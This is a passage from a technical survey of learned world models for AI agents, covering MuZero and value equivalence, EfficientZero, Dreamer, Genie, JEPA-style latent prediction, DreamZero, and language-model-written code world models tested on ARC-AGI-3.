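T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Whether two models count as equivalent depends on which policies and functions the definition includes. If the goal changes so that standing at the door is worth 9 under a green lamp and 5 under a red one, the true average is 7 but the false model gives 9, so the two models are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions rules out more false models until only the true one is left. With two actions and four states, two sufficiently different policies and four sufficiently different functions are enough.

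They also compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. In small test problems, the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the researchers limited the models' complexity. This may be because a small model that tries to predict everything uses some of its capacity on details that planning doesn't need.

With this approach, training partly determines what is relevant, though only among the things the agent can observe. But unlike the reusable models Oh has in mind, a value-equivalent model may have dropped a detail that a new reward depends on.

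### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero's loss doesn't guarantee that its model is value equivalent. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the principle, from *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), which requires only that a model give every policy in Π its true value. A simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard, so a model with zero loss would be properly value equivalent. To test how close real models come, He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout.

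The models predicted rewards almost perfectly a short way ahead, but their errors grew with each further step, even for the policy that had produced the training data. He and colleagues also ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found that the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy a poor value.

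They also removed the search's guidance by giving every action the same prior probability and replacing the learned values with random imagined continuations. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but much less well than planning with the true dynamics. Normally, the policy steers MuZero's search towards familiar actions, for which the model is accurate. He and colleagues therefore suspect that the model helps mainly by letting the network represent values and policies better, and only to a limited extent by finding new plans.

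Their test is harder on the model than MuZero's usual search, which doesn't depend on long random continuations. In Go, the learned model supported very long searches, so planning with such a model can clearly help a lot. But those searches also followed the learned policy, so they don't show that the model was accurate for moves the policy would rarely choose. A parcel robot that always used the main corridor could likewise plan well there with a badly wrong model of the back stairs.

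### Learning from two hours of play

MuZero does badly when it has little data. Ye and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps, or about two hours, of play in each. Its median score was 23% of human performance. With the same amount of play, their modified version, EfficientZero, reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%, though the mean is less informative because a few games dominate it. EfficientZero outscored the human testers, who also had about two hours of practice, in 14 of the 26 games.

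EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero:

- It trains the model to predict the next latent state. After each action, it compares the output of g with the latent state that h computes from the real next observation.
- It predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In the game Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to tell in exactly which frame the point will be lost.
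- It corrects outdated value targets. Old recordings show what happened under an earlier, worse policy, so EfficientZero uses fewer of their rewards and estimates the rest with a new search.

When Ye and colleagues removed these changes one at a time, the median fell to 34% without the first, 55% without the second and 84% without the third. The first change, predicting the next latent state, matters most because a reward is a single number, often zero, while a latent state consists of hundreds of numbers. They also tried to reconstruct screen images from the models' predicted latent states. This worked reasonably well for EfficientZero but failed without the first change.

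This is evidence against training a model only on what planning needs, at least when data are scarce. Such training lets the model leave out irrelevant details, but it also provides little information for learning which details are relevant. Unlike some other world models, EfficientZero still doesn't have to predict every pixel.

### Outside games, and what people still supplied

MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state, so it can't represent that the same push might open a door or leave it stuck. The original version also doesn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several later variants, including Stochastic MuZero, which handles chance, and Sampled MuZero, which handles sets of actions too large to examine in full.

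MuZero has a real-world use in video compression, as He and colleagues mention. Mandhane and colleagues applied it in 2022 to VP9, a format for online video. The encoder must decide how much data to use for each frame while keeping the whole video within a limit. Data saved on a still scene can be used for a later car chase, so the decision requires planning. The task is useful outside games but shares one of their main advantages, because an agent can compress the same video again and again.

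MuZero learned its own vocabulary of states and its own dynamics, but "without the rules" describes only its search. During training on Go, a program with the complete rules still carried out every move and determined the winner. People also supplied:

- The reward. In board games it was the result, and in Atari it came from the points on the screen.
- The set of actions. In Atari there were 18, and in board games the environment also listed the legal moves in the current position.
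- The form of the observations. In chess, MuZero received the last 100 positions instead of eight because some draws depend on what happened many moves earlier.
- Resets. After every game, the environment returned to a starting position.
- Repetition. MuZero could play as many games as the computers had time for, and losing one did no harm.

A designer could give the parcel robot a reward and a list of actions just as easily. Resets and repetition are harder to provide, because after each attempt someone has to shut the door and carry the parcel back to the storeroom.

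## Learning to predict what comes next, from Dreamer to video world models

A parcel robot that makes ten deliveries a day receives ten rewards, while its camera records hundreds of thousands of images. MuZero would learn from those images only what helps it plan. Other world models learn mainly by predicting what an agent will observe next, or a latent summary of it. Some can do this without rewards, and some learn from video without recorded actions.

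### Practising in an imagined game

Around 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module, the world model, which learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the modern use of the term to this work in their survey *World Models*. The paper that made the idea popular has the same title. In it, David Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent for a car-racing game from three parts:

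- A vision network compresses each image into 32 numbers, from which it can roughly rebuild the image.
- A memory network predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and what came before. It outputs probabilities, since the same action can have several results.
- A controller with only 867 weights turns the 32 numbers and the memory into steering, acceleration and braking.

They trained the first two parts on 10,000 recorded drives with random actions, then searched for good controller weights. The agent scored 906 on average, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Without the memory network, it scored 632.

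In a second experiment, the controller had to dodge fireballs in a version of the shooter Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it entirely inside the memory network's predictions and then moved it to the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 time steps, above the 750 required. They had made the predicted game more random than the real one so that the controller couldn't rely on the network's mistakes.

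Random driving was enough to collect data on most of what happens on a race track, but random actions wouldn't be enough in a building where a robot has to open three doors to reach a fourth. An agent there has to alternate between improving its model and improving its policy, because a better policy reaches places the model has no data on.

### How Dreamer works

Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced the first Dreamer agent in *Dream to Control* (2020) and the third, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Each agent acts, stores what happened, trains its model on the stored experience, trains its policy inside the model, and acts again. This loop has the same structure as Sutton's Dyna, but Dreamer works with images instead of a short list of states.

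At each time step t, DreamerV3's model does four things:

1. A recurrent network updates a memory h from the previous memory, latent variables and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. An encoder combines this memory with the new observation xₜ and draws the latent variables zₜ from a distribution q(z | hₜ, xₜ).
3. A dynamics predictor estimates the same variables without the observation, as a distribution p(z | hₜ).
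4. Three further networks use h and z to predict the observation, the reward rₜ and whether the episode continues, cₜ.

Together, h and z form the latent state. Because z is drawn at random, the model, unlike MuZero's dynamics function, can represent a door that opens on four pushes out of five.

Training reduces the sum, over all steps of a recorded sequence, of

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

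where

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(z | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(z | hₜ)) ])

L_pred is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and sg means that training treats the enclosed part as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the dynamics predictor towards the encoder. L_rep moves the encoder towards latent variables that are easier to predict, but has a tenth of L_dyn's weight so that the encoder doesn't discard everything that is hard to predict. Once the KL divergence is below 1, neither term affects training.

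Suppose a door opens on 80% of pushes, and one latent variable records whether it opened. Ignoring the threshold of 1, if the dynamics predictor gives "open" a probability of 0.8, the divergence is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 when the door opens and ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 when it sticks, or 0.50 on average. The average would be 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and about 0.64 for a prediction of 0.95. The loss is lowest when the dynamics predictor predicts the true probability.

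To train the policy, Dreamer starts from latent states in its recorded experience and imagines 15 steps from each. The policy chooses an action, f updates the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies z, and the reward network supplies a reward. It doesn't generate any images in this phase. A second network, the critic, estimates the value v of each latent state, so that rewards after the fifteenth step count too. The return of an imagined step is

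Rₜ = rₜ + γ · cₜ · [ (1 − λ) · vₜ₊₁ + λ · Rₜ₊₁ ]

With λ = 0.95, the return depends mostly on imagined rewards and slightly on the critic. Training then makes actions more likely if their return was higher than the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for varied behaviour. In the real environment, Dreamer takes the policy's action without any search, unlike MuZero.

Earlier agents of this kind needed new settings for each task, partly because rewards vary widely in size. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9 and 1 into 0.69. It also divides returns by their typical range, but never by less than 1, because dividing by a smaller number would magnify noise when rewards are rare.

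### Diamonds and real robots

DreamerV3 used one configuration to learn more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, and did better than methods that experts had tuned for each domain. The best-known task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials in a landscape that is new each time. The player has to collect wood, make a pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, and continue until they have an iron pickaxe, which can break diamond ore. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, using one graphics processor each and no human examples.

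People did help the agent in other ways. They gave it a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, so it never faced the long stretch without rewards that MuZero failed to get through in Montezuma's Revenge. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster, because breaking one normally requires holding a button down for hundreds of steps, which an agent that explores by random actions is very unlikely to do.

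In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues trained an earlier version of Dreamer directly on four physical robots, with no simulator. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour. The researchers then pushed it with a pole, and within ten more minutes it learned to withstand the pushes or get up again. One robot arm learned from camera images to move balls between two bins, and after eight hours it was moving 2.5 balls a minute. Two model-free methods learned only to pick up a ball and drop it back into the same bin.

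A second arm worked near large windows, and its performance collapsed when sunrise changed the colours in its images, then recovered after several more hours of learning. The robots needed so little time because the policy practised on imagined steps while the real arm was moving. The walking robot's reward, however, was a carefully written formula based on its joint angles and speed, and someone had to carry the robot back whenever it reached the edge of the floor.

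### Learning from recorded play

Some tasks are too dangerous for an agent to learn by trying them. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 didn't interact with the game until the final test. The model first learned to predict the video from the actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by trial and error in play simulated by the model.

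Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of one-hour Minecraft games and a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent trained only on recordings to obtain a diamond, and it did so at normal digging speed, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The method would have to become much more reliable before anyone could trust a delivery robot trained this way on its first day.

In what may be the most useful result, the model responded to actions almost as accurately as with the full record when the researchers gave it all the video but the actions for only 100 hours. A model could therefore learn most of what it needs to know about an environment from video alone, and learn how the controls affect that environment from a small amount of video labelled with actions.

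### Genie and actions that nobody recorded

The first Genie model needed no recorded actions at all. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Genie*, trained it on 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games. The video shows a figure running and jumping but not which buttons the player pressed. Genie infers a substitute, called a latent action, with a pair of networks:

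ãₜ = E(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁)  and  x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(x₁, …, xₜ, ãₜ)

The encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarises the change as one of eight codes. The decoder predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. Without a limit on what it could pass on, the encoder would copy the next frame. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, so training favours codes for the information that most improves the prediction and can't be inferred from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is mainly what the player did. A larger model then learns to generate the next frame from earlier frames and a code, and a person can play by choosing the codes.

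The model learns the codes without being told what they mean, so a new player has to try each one to find out what it does. A code that moves one figure left usually does the same in other scenes. Bruce and colleagues also used the codes to train an agent from videos of a game that Genie had not seen. The agent learned to imitate the codes in the videos, and 200 labelled examples were enough to translate them into real button presses. It then played as well as an agent trained with the true actions.

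The method should work less well where the agent doesn't cause most of the unpredictable changes. In a video from a busy corridor, a colleague who suddenly opens the door changes the image more than a robot that turns its wheels slightly, so the codes could describe the colleague's action instead of the robot's.

Later versions look more like ordinary video games. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turns a single image into a three-dimensional environment that a person or AI agent can control with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and generates 24 frames a second from a text description. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the model uses up to a minute of earlier frames, and DeepMind has tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games, inside its environments.

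The current version, announced on 27 October in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), adds sound and lets users change the weather, the camera angle or the characters by typing while the scene runs. Other Gemini models interpret these requests and keep events coherent.

Published figures differ on how long a Genie 4 scene lasts. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, says the model supports "around a minute of continuous interaction". TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), reports up to two minutes of consistency and calls this double Genie 3's limit. However, DeepMind had described Genie 3 as consistent for "multiple minutes". The figures may refer to different things, such as the length of a session and the time before objects visibly change.

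DeepMind says that visual details drift and objects can fail to persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complex changes or when the user moves around the scene. It also says that interactions among several independent agents are still hard to model and that the system doesn't reproduce real places exactly. These errors may not matter much to a film-maker, but an agent practising the parcel task in Genie 4 might put the parcel down in the storeroom, look at the office, and come back to find the parcel gone. It could then learn that putting things down makes them disappear.

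So far, Genie 4 has only exploratory uses in robotics. In DeepMind's example, a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a multi-step plan for a robot and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the video is running. Genie 4 then shows a robot carrying them out. This can help people inspect a plan, but a caption such as "pick up the pipette" doesn't specify the motor movements that a real arm would need. DeepMind lists training agents such as SIMA in Genie 4's environments as a future application.

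### Predicting latent states instead of images

The parcel robot's lamp changes colour at random between red, coded as 1, and green, coded as 0. However large a model is, if it predicts the image with a single best guess, it can do no better than guess 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. Dreamer and modern video generators avoid this intermediate guess by sampling one of the possible colours, but they still have to represent the lamp.

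In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a different solution, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns the present and future observations into latent states, and a predictor estimates the future state from the present one and any action the agent takes. Training compares this estimate with the encoded future state without reconstructing the image, so if the encoder leaves out the lamp, the lamp no longer adds to the error.

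The error also falls to zero if the encoder gives every image the same latent state. Researchers call this collapse, and every JEPA needs a way to prevent it. One way is to compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that receives no training signal. Another, SIGReg, adds a penalty unless the latent states of many images spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) used the first method in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained the encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video with large parts hidden. It learned to predict the latent states of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how the latent state changes when a robot arm moves. This training used less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a public collection of recordings of people remotely controlling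 a robot arm.

To perform a task, the robot receives an image of the desired result. It samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the latent state after each, keeps the ones that end closest to the latent state of the goal image, and samples again around those. After one movement it takes a new image and repeats the process. The researchers tried this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data:

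| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo is a policy trained to imitate robot demonstrations. Each laboratory made only about ten attempts per task, so the percentages are rough. To help V-JEPA 2 with the longer tasks, the researchers also gave it extra images showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination. They had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well, because the model had to infer the directions of the arm's coordinate axes from the image alone.

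### Planning at several timescales

Those intermediate images are needed because planning one small movement at a time works badly for distant goals. Prediction errors add up over many steps, and the number of possible movement sequences grows very quickly. The movement that brings the latent state closest to the goal may also be the wrong one. For example, an arm can get closer to matching the goal image by moving its hand straight to the destination without the cup.

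Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, divide the problem among several models that learn together. LeCun is a co-author and the work comes partly from AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta. The lowest model predicts short steps. Each higher model has its own latent space, which it computes from the latent states below, and its steps take twice as long. The loss at each level is

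L = average of ‖F(z, a) − z′‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here F predicts the next latent state from actions and earlier latent states, z′ is the actual next latent state, and Z stands for all the latent states in a batch. At the higher levels, a is a summary of several actions.

To plan, the agent searches for a few long steps that the top model predicts will bring it as close as possible to the goal. The first predicted state on that path becomes the target for the model below, which the agent uses to plan shorter steps toward it. This repeats down to the lowest model, whose steps are actual movements. The agent carries out some of these movements, observes the result and plans again.

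Zhang and colleagues tested this on Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze using images. An ordinary model with one level succeeded in 18% of trials. With three levels, the success rate rose to 73% and planning took less computation, but adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%.

The higher levels kept the robot's position and gradually lost the posture of its legs, although no one had specified that position matters more. The legs swing many times while the robot crosses a room, so their posture is hard to predict far ahead, and training favours latent states that are easy to predict. Distances in the higher latent spaces also matched distances along the corridors better, whereas on the lowest level almost every distant place appeared equally far away.

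HWM, an earlier planner with several timescales but a single latent space, reached only about half of H-JEPA's success in the maze at three levels. When the researchers planned with H-JEPA's lowest model alone and used the third level only to measure the distance to the goal, success was 22%. So the longer steps and the separate latent spaces both contribute to the gain, and neither comes close to 73% without the other.

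The results are less impressive outside the maze. In Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, adding a second level helped, but the three-level model did badly. Zhang and colleagues suspect it had too little data, since the recordings are short and it could use only 58% of the transitions. In the two manipulation tasks, fast and slow changes were less distinct, and the higher levels discarded little.

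*WARP-JEPA* (2026) leaves a trained hierarchy unchanged and adds networks that learn to propose plans for it. The four-level model's success rate rises from 62% to as much as 89% in the ant maze, but stays near zero on Push-T with either method.

On real video from DROID, H-JEPA's encoder learned to identify the room and discard the arm, and planning failed completely. This problem doesn't show up with the random lamp. The room, lighting and objects differ between recordings, but the room stays the same throughout each one, so it is very easy to predict, while the arm moves. Spreading out the latent states didn't prevent the failure, because states that encode only the room are also spread out across recordings.

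Zhang and colleagues fixed it by adding a network that must infer the action taken between two successive latent states, which is possible only if those states contain information about the arm. Genie's encoder also infers actions from successive observations, but it has to learn its own action codes, while H-JEPA is given the real actions and uses them to learn what information to keep. With this addition, a two-level H-JEPA produced plans closer to the human operators' movements than a one-level model did. The researchers made this comparison on recorded data and have not yet used H-JEPA to control a physical arm. HWM has controlled one, and it succeeded in 70% of pick-and-place trials when given only a final goal image, while a one-level model failed every time.

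### Robots that predict video and actions together

Most general-purpose robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements without searching through possible futures. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues point out in *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) that such a network may not explicitly predict what its actions will do, while a world model may generate plausible futures that ignore what the robot's body can do.

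A world action model combines the two by predicting future video and the robot's movements together. Nvidia's *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that was trained further on robot recordings. Given recent images and an instruction, it generates a short video of what comes next and the actions that would produce it. After the robot carries out the actions, real images replace the generated ones so that errors in one prediction don't carry over to the next.

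DreamZero completed about 62% of each task on average in real rooms and with objects absent from its training, compared with 27% for the best existing vision-language-action model. It completed about 40% on kinds of task it had not been trained on, such as untying a shoelace. These figures give credit for partly finished tasks, so the share of complete successes is lower. Ten to twenty minutes of video of people or other robots doing the new tasks, without recorded actions, improved the result by more than 40% in relative terms.

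The researchers attribute this to the video generator, which was already trained on videos of many kinds of objects moving. The robot has to find movements that match the generated video, which is easier than learning the whole task from demonstrations. But while V-JEPA 2 compares the predicted consequences of several actions, DreamZero normally generates one future and follows it. If the video shows the robot pulling a door that has to be pushed, the method doesn't search for an alternative.

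### Does predicting pixels waste capacity?

LeCun thinks a world model shouldn't try to reconstruct its sensor data. According to AMI Labs, much of this data is unpredictable and generative approaches don't work well on it. Even where the data is predictable, the loss may give too little weight to important details. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a light that shows whether a door is locked might cover four pixels, or 0.1% of the image, so a model can get the wallpaper right and the light wrong and still have a very low loss. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed this problem in 2018, when their vision network reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom but missed parts of the road in the racing game.

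Generating images also takes time. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they had adapted to the same robot data. Planning each action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes with Cosmos. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites this difference as an advantage of latent prediction. The gap in speed was larger than these times suggest, because the planner tested ten times as many possible movements with V-JEPA 2. The robot placed the cup correctly in 80% of trials with V-JEPA 2 and in none with Cosmos.

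*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that perfect images shouldn't be the final goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what information a latent state has lost. If the locked-door light is missing from the reconstructed image, a person can see that it's gone. A JEPA's error doesn't show what is missing, and H-JEPA's error could be low even when the robot's arm was missing from its latent state.

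Dreamer provides stronger evidence for reconstruction. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner and colleagues compared three ways of training the latent state. Predicting only rewards wasn't enough to solve the tasks, a method that distinguishes latent states without rebuilding images solved about half, and reconstruction did best. When they later blocked parts of DreamerV3's training signal, losing the reconstruction signal hurt performance much more than losing the reward signal. Methods for preventing collapse have improved since 2020, so the first comparison might turn out differently today.

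DreamZero weakens the argument that video models are too slow to control robots. After many technical improvements, it generates video and actions fast enough to update a robot's movements seven times a second. It doesn't have to generate hundreds of possible futures for every movement, which took most of Cosmos's time.

The contrast between predicting pixels and predicting latent states is also less clear than the two camps suggest. Dreamer predicts only latent states when it trains its policy, and most video generators work on compressed images, which they turn into pixels at the end. A JEPA differs in that its latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to rebuild the observation. This helps when the encoder leaves out details the robot doesn't need, such as the lamp. But if the robot's next job is to report when the lamp is red, an encoder that leaves out the lamp has to be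 replaced with a newly trained one, just as a value-equivalent model may need new training when the reward changes.

The evidence favours latent prediction for choosing among many possible movements. Pixels are still a reliable training signal for learning what a latent state should contain, but a JEPA needs extra terms in its loss to learn this as reliably. Comparisons between whole systems can't show much more than this, because V-JEPA 2, Cosmos and DreamZero differ in size, training data and how they choose actions.

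People disagree partly because they want different things from a world model. The *Roadmap* recounts that in 2026 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li distinguished between renderers, which generate pixels; simulators, which predict how states change; and planners, which propose actions. Genie 4 is mainly a renderer, Dreamer's recurrent network and dynamics predictor form a simulator, and DreamZero is both a renderer and a planner. The *Roadmap* objects that these categories describe only a model's outputs, and that a single internal representation could support all three.

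Even so, the distinction prevents the common mistake of judging one function by another. A viewer can see at once whether Genie 4's river looks like water, but can only tell whether the model has kept track of a parcel behind a closed door when someone opens it. A planner depends far more on the model tracking the parcel than on the water looking real.

In the TechCrunch report, Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, predicts hybrid world models in which Gemini writes code and text, and Genie uses them to simulate reality in real time. The code could store the parcel's position as an ordinary variable, so the position wouldn't drift when the camera turns away.

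## Agents that write their own models as programs

Language models can now write a model of an environment as ordinary code, which is tested against the agent's own experience. This program, called a code world model, takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Like hand-written game rules, it is exact and readable, but nobody has to know the rules beforehand.

### Act, write, replay, repair, plan

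The method is a loop with five steps:

1. The agent acts and records each transition: the state before, the action and the state after.
2. A language model writes a program that should reproduce these transitions.
3. A checker runs the program on every recorded state and action and compares the output with what really happened.
4. If there is a mismatch, the language model repairs the program.
5. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the agent searches inside it for a plan. It carries out the plan until a prediction fails, adds the failure to the record and returns to step 2.

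Suppose an agent sees this screen and has four buttons, with no instructions:

```
#######
#R..B.#
#..#..#
#....G#
#######
```

R, B and G are red, blue and green squares, and # is a grey block. The agent presses button 1, and the red square moves one cell to the right. Button 2 moves it down. The agent presses button 1 again, and nothing happens because a grey block is in the way. From these three transitions, the language model writes a program in which buttons 1 to 4 move the red square right, down, left and up unless a grey block stops it. The agent hasn't tried buttons 3 and 4, but the language model's training text includes the code of many games, in which the controls usually work this way.

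The program reproduces all three transitions. The green square looks like a goal, so the agent searches for a path to it and finds one with four moves: down, right, right, right. The first three predictions are correct. On the fourth move, the program predicts that the red square will enter the green one, but on the real screen the red square does not move. The language model now has to write a program that reproduces all seven transitions.

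At least two repairs would work. The green square could be solid, like the grey blocks, or it could be a door that opens once something else has happened. Replaying the record can't settle this, because the agent has tried the green square only once. So the agent moves the red square up two cells to the blue one, which disappears. The language model guesses that the blue square was a key:

```
def step(s, button):
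    target = neighbour(s.red, button)
    locked = s.blue is not None
    if target in s.walls or (target == s.green and locked):
        return s
    blue = None if target == s.blue else s.blue
    return s._replace(red=target, blue=blue)
```

The new plan is to move down twice and then right, which completes the level. The agent has used twelve actions, while someone who guessed immediately that the blue square was a key could have finished in six. But the agent starts the next level with a program that contains the rules for walls, keys and doors, so it may not need any experiments.

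A line of code saying "on turn seven, don't move" would also have reproduced the record, but it would be useless on the next level. One way to exclude such programs is the principle of minimum description length, which favours the program m that makes

L(m) + L(D | m)

as small as possible. L(m) is the length of the program, and L(D | m) is the length of the extra information needed to reconstruct the record D with the program's help. Special cases make the program longer with each new surprise, while a general rule stays short.

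### WorldCoder, PoE-World and programs for playing games

Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis used this loop in their 2024 agent, WorldCoder. They also required the program to allow some sequence of actions that leads to a reward, a requirement they call optimism. If the goal is to reach the green square, a program in which that square is always solid fails this requirement, so the agent has a reason to look for a way to open it.

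WorldCoder built a working model of Sokoban, the box-pushing game, within its first 50 actions. Neural methods, including DreamerV3, needed more than a million steps to learn simple levels. The comparison favours WorldCoder because its language model's training data included text about Sokoban, while DreamerV3 started with no knowledge of the game. Tang and colleagues therefore also tested a version with teleporting gates, which the usual game doesn't have, and WorldCoder learned that too. But it received each state as a list of objects with positions, so people had already chosen the terms for describing the game. It also assumed that an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

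PoE-World, which Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the assumption about results. Its model consists of many small programs, each of which gives probabilities for one aspect of what happens next. The model multiplies them:

p(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π pᵢ(s′ | s, a)^θᵢ

The weights θᵢ are fitted to the data, so a program that predicts badly loses its influence. Suppose one program gives the parcel robot's door an 80% chance of opening, and another, which applies only on Sundays, gives it 1%. If both weights are 1, the product for "opens" is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and for "stays shut" it is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. Scaling these to sum to 1 gives the door about a 4% chance of opening on a Sunday. The language model can therefore correct the world model by adding a few lines about Sundays, without rewriting the rest.

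PoE-World, a system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, built models of two Atari games from short demonstrations. An agent that planned with these models earned points in Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored 0 after 20 billion frames. However, MuZero learned only from the screen and its own attempts, while PoE-World had a demonstration and a separate program that identified the objects on the screen.

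Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the written rules of a game and a few recorded matches. The model then wrote a program that lists the legal moves, computes the next position and determines the winner, and a tree search used the program to choose moves. For card games, the model also wrote a function that proposes hidden cards consistent with what a player has seen. The researchers tested this in 2025 on ten games, four of which they had invented. In nine of them, the system did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. This is good evidence that a language model plays better when it can search using an exact program, but weaker evidence that it can discover the rules, since it was given them.

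### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a test made up of games that its own studio designed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper about the test, describes the 135 games. Each has a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use some or all of five buttons, an undo function and clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win.

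The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. Players can rely only on very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and that some figures pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

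Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the total number of participants as 458. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²

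up to a limit slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an agent that doesn't finish a game can't get full marks by being quick on the early levels.

Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an agent can think for hours or try a million moves in its own program without lowering it. This makes an accurate model very valuable. A typical person scores well below 100%, because people vary and many don't finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

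### How models failed in May

When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Newer models did no better in May. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation went through 160 recordings of two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It found three common types of failure:

- The model noticed what an action did but didn't find the rule. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by the fourth step that one button turned the container, and by the sixth that another applied the paint, but it never combined the two.
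- The model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks.
- The model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never gave up its false theory.

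All three failures occurred in the middle of the loop. The models acted and observed, but they didn't turn their observations into a complete set of rules or test their rules against the record.

Also in May, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.5 carry out the whole loop in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. The model maintained Python code that predicted the next state, converted between states and screens, and planned. One supplied program compared the predicted screens with all the recorded ones, and another carried out plans and stopped at the first wrong prediction. A controller regularly prompted the model to replace special cases in its code with general rules. None of this was specific to any one game.

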